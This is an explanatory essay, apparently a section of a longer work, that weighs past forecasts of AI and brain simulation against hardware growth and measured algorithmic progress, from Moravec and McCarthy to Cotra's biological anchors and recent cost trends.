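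One lifetime may also be too little to count on the human side of the comparison. A country has to train thousands of children to produce a Go champion, and most of them never get close. When the champion retires, somebody else has to start from the beginning. A machine's training, by contrast, can be copied, as Moravec pointed out in 1998. A million copies of GLM-5, each writing 50 tokens per second, would take about 20 days to do as much computing as the model's entire training required.

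## Whether hardware or algorithms set the pace, judged by past forecasts

Language models do skilled work with less computing power than many estimates give for the brain, but far more than any computer had when AI research began. Researchers have long disagreed about whether slow machines or missing ideas held the field back. Several included dates in their forecasts, and most of those dates have passed or are close.

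### Slow machines or missing ideas

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) argued that AI programs improve as fast as researchers get faster hardware. Computers became about a hundred thousand times more powerful from 1960 to 1990, but AI groups were short of money and moved from million-dollar mainframes to cheap workstations. Nearly all of these machines ran about a million instructions per second. After 1990, the power available to each program doubled every year, and computers began to read print, take dictation and steer cars. Programs that read print at 10 million instructions per second relied on hand-designed shape detectors, while those running at 100 million could learn unusual typefaces from examples.

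John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name and was Moravec's adviser at Stanford, took the opposite view. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (McCarthy, 2007), he wrote that the computers of thirty years earlier had been fast enough, if only people had known how to program them. When a program needed enormous computation to do what a person does, he concluded that its designers didn't understand the task. He thought most researchers agreed that the field needed fundamental new ideas, so nobody could predict when human-level AI would arrive.

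The economist Robin Hanson questioned Moravec's evidence in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998). He pointed out that progress had followed hardware in chess, vision and speech, but that many AI researchers had avoided these fields because they obviously needed fast machines. These researchers had instead chosen problems where they thought programs lacked knowledge, and Moravec hadn't shown that faster machines would help there. Hanson also asked whether it would be better to fire most researchers and give the rest supercomputers.

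Moravec replied with a simple model in which computing costs halve every year. In it, a thousand researchers with ordinary workstations would have brain-level machines in year 20. If a similar total budget were split among only ten researchers, they would have such machines in year 14, but he doubted that ten people could make enough discoveries by then. So he accepted that hardware alone isn't enough, and claimed only that it was the main limit under the conditions of the time.

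Rich Sutton, a pioneer of programs that learn by trial and error, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that programs built around human knowledge of a subject do well for a while, then lose to general methods, above all search and learning, that can use more computing power. On this view, better hardware leads to more capable programs only if people invent methods that turn the extra operations into better results.

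McCarthy called the weakness of programs that play the board game Go scandalous and blamed it on their inability to divide the board into smaller positions, as people do. Within ten years a program had beaten the world's best players, but it used large-scale search and learning, as Sutton's account would suggest. McCarthy could still have replied that a program that needs millions of practice games lacks something people have. The result therefore counts against his expectation of how progress would come, but it doesn't show that a much more efficient program is impossible.

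### Moravec's and Kurzweil's dates

Moravec changed his forecast several times, as he recounts in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004).

| Date of forecast | Operations per second to match the brain | Machine | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1970s | 10^12 | A million linked chips, for a few billion dollars | In about ten years |
| Late 1970s | 10^12 | A supercomputer | In about twenty years |
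| Mid-1980s | 10^13 | A $10,000 computer | 2020 to 2030 |
| 1998 | 10^14 | A $1,000 computer | Before 2030 |

The first date assumed an effort on the scale of the Apollo program, which nobody funded. The second was accurate for hardware, since the best supercomputers of 1998 could do a few trillion operations per second. No humanlike machine followed, but by then Moravec had raised his estimate for the brain a hundredfold. He also expected supercomputers to be used for physics, where they were more valuable. The theory that machine intelligence arrives once hardware is powerful enough is hard to refute if the estimate of the power needed keeps rising. The 1998 forecast is therefore the best one to judge, since its price and date are fixed.

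Moravec's speed target has been met early, if one FLOP counts as one instruction. A $1,000 graphics card from 2025 does roughly 10^14 FLOP/s at the 16-bit precision common in AI. But Moravec also expected memory to keep growing with speed, at about one byte for each instruction per second, so his brain-level computer would have 100 terabytes. The card has 16 gigabytes, about 6,000 times less, and GLM-5 would fill the memory of 46 such cards.

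Moravec also predicted that factories would train robots' programs on much larger computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the robots' own, and then copy the results. At 10^17 FLOP/s, such a computer would need about two years to train GLM-5 but 160 years to train Grok 4. He was right that training would be done on larger computers and the results copied, but the largest models needed far more training than he allowed for.

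He was more accurate about the order in which machines would gain abilities. He compared progress to a flood that had covered arithmetic and was reaching chess and theorem proving, with movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the highest ground. He expected machines to master those too within about fifty years, by the late 2040s. Models that can prove theorems but overlook the steam above a coffee mug fit this order well.

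The inventor Ray Kurzweil made similar forecasts. In Edge's *The Singularity*, an interview from the early 2000s, he said that in about twenty years $1,000 would buy 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, his figure for the brain. The 2025 card falls short of that by a factor of about 200. According to AI Impacts, he wrote in his 2005 book that he expected computers to pass the Turing test, by conversing as convincingly as people, before the end of the 2020s.

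Kurzweil's 2029 forecast could still come true, and looks far more plausible than it did in 2005. But he expected the software to come largely from the brain. He noted that brain-scanning data was doubling about every year, and IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* says the forecast depended on researchers reverse engineering the brain by then. Language models instead learned mostly from text. Carboncopies, an organization that promotes brain emulation, argues that if computing clusters costing $100 billion to $1 trillion don't produce human-level AI, the missing ideas may have to come from neuroscience.

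### Biological anchors

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra made the most detailed attempt to turn estimates of the brain's computing power into a date. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, she started with how much computing the brain does, then estimated how much computing it would take to train a neural network that does the same amount. She reduced that figure each year to allow for better algorithms, and looked for the year when somebody could afford the training.

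Nobody knew how much training was needed, so Cotra averaged several guesses, the "biological anchors", which ranged from the computing a brain does in a lifetime to the computing done by all of evolution. This gave a median date in the early 2050s for AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In 2023, Tom Davidson added the effect of AI speeding up AI research, which brought the date forward to 2043.

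Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) explains where the Bio Anchors forecast went wrong, using a comparison that John Crox published in 2025. The important quantity is effective compute, the operations available for training multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use them. Cotra and Davidson expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold, as computing grew 3.6-fold and algorithmic efficiency threefold. They had predicted spending and hardware prices fairly well but expected algorithms to improve by only about 30% a year.

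Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study of image classifiers, which found that the computing power needed to train a program to match one from 2012 had fallen 44-fold in seven years. She assumed slower progress for more general AI, and said she had spent less time on this number than on any other main part of the model.

The growth rate matters so much because the gap was so large. If AI had to cross twelve orders of magnitude, it would take about 22 years at 3.6-fold a year, but only 12 at 10.7-fold. A tenfold error in the estimate of training compute would shift the date by less than two years at either rate. Going from the bottom to the top of Carlsmith's range for the brain, 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, would delay it by about seven years at the slower rate and four at the faster, assuming that training compute rises in proportion. Uncertainty about the brain's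 computing power therefore mattered less for predicting when AI would arrive than uncertainty about the speed of algorithmic progress.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, rejected the whole method in 2021. He didn't trust the anchors. He also expected new kinds of AI to make the calculation irrelevant, because it assumed a steady trend in algorithms, which can't represent a discovery that changes what is possible. If current methods would take until the 2050s, he argued, people would find better ones first.

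Astral Codex Ten concludes that Yudkowsky was probably right to expect an earlier date, but that no such break has occurred. Progress has mostly followed measurable trends, apart from a faster rise after 2024, when models began to use more computation to reason before answering. Other critics identified the model's weak point more exactly. The blogger Nostalgebraist noticed how much the model depended on a few poorly supported numbers. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems, objected that Cotra had used single values for quantities she should have treated as uncertain. This made her too confident, and she gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as many forecasters now expect.

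With the measured growth rates, Davidson's model predicts artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across intellectual work, in 2030. This is also a forecast, so it can't confirm that the anchors were right. The record does show that predicting when AI will arrive from hardware needs also requires a good estimate of algorithmic progress.

### How fast algorithms improve

Progress is easiest to measure in price. Roodman and Bye (2026) calculated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

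How quickly the cost of reaching a given score falls depends on the task and how long ago the score was first achieved. Costs fell 7- to 10-fold a year for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. When a score was new, the cost of reaching it fell 75-fold a year, but two years later it was falling only 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium until competitors catch up.

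Prices therefore reflect competition and hardware as well as algorithms. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tried to isolate the effect of algorithms by looking only at open models, which many companies can sell, and dividing out the fall in hardware prices. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, this left about a threefold gain a year from algorithms. If the same gain applied to the 13-fold fall, algorithms would account for a little over two fifths of it on a logarithmic scale.

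A lower price for a given score doesn't always make work cheaper. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found that prices adjusted for quality only about halved each year, while the price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models used more tokens. The yearly rate also depended heavily on the choice of tests. Leaving out those whose answers might have leaked into training data changed it by about two thirds.

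The pace of progress in training is even less certain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects estimates of how much less computing it takes each year to train a model to the same level, ranging from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. Its best guess is tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives 4- to 8-fold for two families of Meta's models, also with wide margins of error.

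Some of this progress comes from data rather than algorithms. For example, the small language model DistilBERT learned from the outputs of a larger one. It kept 97% of the larger model's abilities and took 3% as much computing to train, not counting the computing used to train the larger model.

Scale may explain much of the rest. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) examined an earlier estimate that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements from a small modern transformer one at a time and measured how much more computing the model then needed. Most improvements saved less than half the computing. Together, the improvements, including the change from LSTMs to transformers, gave a 7.9-fold gain, compared with the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying their separate gains.

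They then trained networks of different sizes and found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with the amount of computing, from about 8-fold to 29-fold within their tests. Extrapolated to the scale of 2023, their results account for a 3,360-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer and a better balance between network size and the amount of training data account for 88% of that gain. Both changes matter more in larger training runs.

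If this is right, some of the progress that looked like a steady stream of new ideas came from using a few ideas on ever larger machines. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the computing used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. However, the conclusion is a long extrapolation from experiments that used less than 10^18 FLOPs to runs of about 10^23.

McCarthy's claim about old computers was almost certainly wrong for programs that learn from large amounts of data. A machine that did a million operations per second, as AI researchers had in 1977, would do about 3 × 10^13 in a year. That is less than a three-hundredth of the operations in the smallest runs used to measure the transformer's advantage, so the transformer, the most important recent idea in language modeling, would probably have been of little use on it. A completely different kind of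 program might still have worked, but nobody has found one.

Moravec's position also needs correcting. Hardware was necessary, but the same hardware running LSTMs would have produced much weaker language models. Sutton's account fits the evidence best, because the most important ideas made good use of more computing power.

### Forecasts of brain simulation

Forecasts of brain simulation have a worse record, partly because they depend on data as well as computers. Henry Markram, who led the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland, said in 2009 that it was possible to build a human brain within ten years. He was counting on faster supercomputers and on rules, learned from small samples of rodent tissue, that could predict unmeasured wiring. In 2015 his group published a model of a piece of rat cortex with about 31,000 neurons, roughly one for every three million in a human brain.

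By 2019 the promise had failed, and computers were too slow to fulfill it. Simulating a whole human brain in real time, with neurons as detailed as those in the mouse cortex run, would take about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s of useful arithmetic. That run used only about 2% of its machine's rated speed, so at the same efficiency the human simulation would need a computer rated at about 10^23 FLOP/s. The fastest supercomputer of 2019 was rated at about 1.5 × 10^17 FLOP/s. The wiring and the properties of most human neurons were also unknown, so a faster machine alone would not have produced a working copy of a brain.

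Sandberg and Bostrom made a more careful forecast in 2008. They estimated when a $1 million supercomputer would be powerful enough to simulate the brain at each level of detail, without predicting that anyone would have the data needed for the simulation. Their dates were 2019 for a spiking network, 2033 for neurons divided into compartments, 2044 for a model with the cell's small molecules, and 2111 for one with the random behavior of single molecules.

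For the 2019 date to be right, $1 million had to buy 10^18 FLOP/s by then. The first supercomputer with that speed, Frontier, arrived in 2022 and cost about $600 million. The price forecast was therefore much too optimistic, and the later dates will probably be missed too, because they assume that prices keep falling quickly. The estimate of the speed needed has held up better, since CerebroSim ran its spiking network in 2026 on hardware with a peak of 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s.

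In *Future projections for mammalian whole-brain simulations* (2025), Igarashi extrapolated from trends in supercomputers and brain data. He expects a cellular-level simulation of a whole mouse brain around 2034, a marmoset brain around 2044, and a human brain probably later. At first sight, CerebroSim, with 86 billion neurons, seems to have disproved this forecast within about a year.

CerebroSim's result and Igarashi's projection can both be right because they concern different goals. CerebroSim showed that a computer can run a network of simple neurons as large as a human brain, with connections chosen partly at random. Igarashi's projection depends on progress in classifying cells, mapping connections and recording activity, so he evidently means a model based on measurements of a real species' brain. Such a model of a mouse brain could easily come decades before one of a human brain,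 even though a network the size of a human brain has already run.

The computing requirements also make his dates plausible. The mouse cortex model had 9 million neurons and ran 32 times slower than real time on Fugaku. A whole mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, so simulating it in real time at the same level of detail would need about 250 times Fugaku's speed, or 63 times El Capitan's. If computing speed keeps tripling every two years, that will take until about 2034. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse's, which adds 13 years. These estimates assume that memory keeps pace with computing speed, which it hasn't so far, and that the data needed to build the models becomes available.

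### Why better AI software doesn't make the simulation cheaper

The rapid fall in AI costs won't bring these dates forward by the same amount. At 13-fold a year, the cost of reaching a given test score would fall about 370,000-fold in five years. An AI company can replace its whole program as long as the new one gives equally good answers, whereas a neuron-by-neuron simulation has to calculate what each neuron does. However good language models become, a simulation with 10^14 synapses, each receiving one spike per second, still has to process 10^14 arriving spikes every second.

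Simulation has its own software improvements, such as event-driven updating and surrogate models. But a simulation that must reproduce the effect of every spike at every synapse needs at least about one operation per spike per synapse.

AI can help more with building the model than with running it. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* reports that experts spent over 3.5 hours per neuron correcting the computer's tracing of a cubic millimeter of human cortex. At that rate, correcting the tracing of a whole human brain would take about 300 billion hours. Better image-recognition software is quickly reducing the correction time, so a measured map of the brain's wiring could arrive much sooner. Running the finished model would still take as many operations per second.
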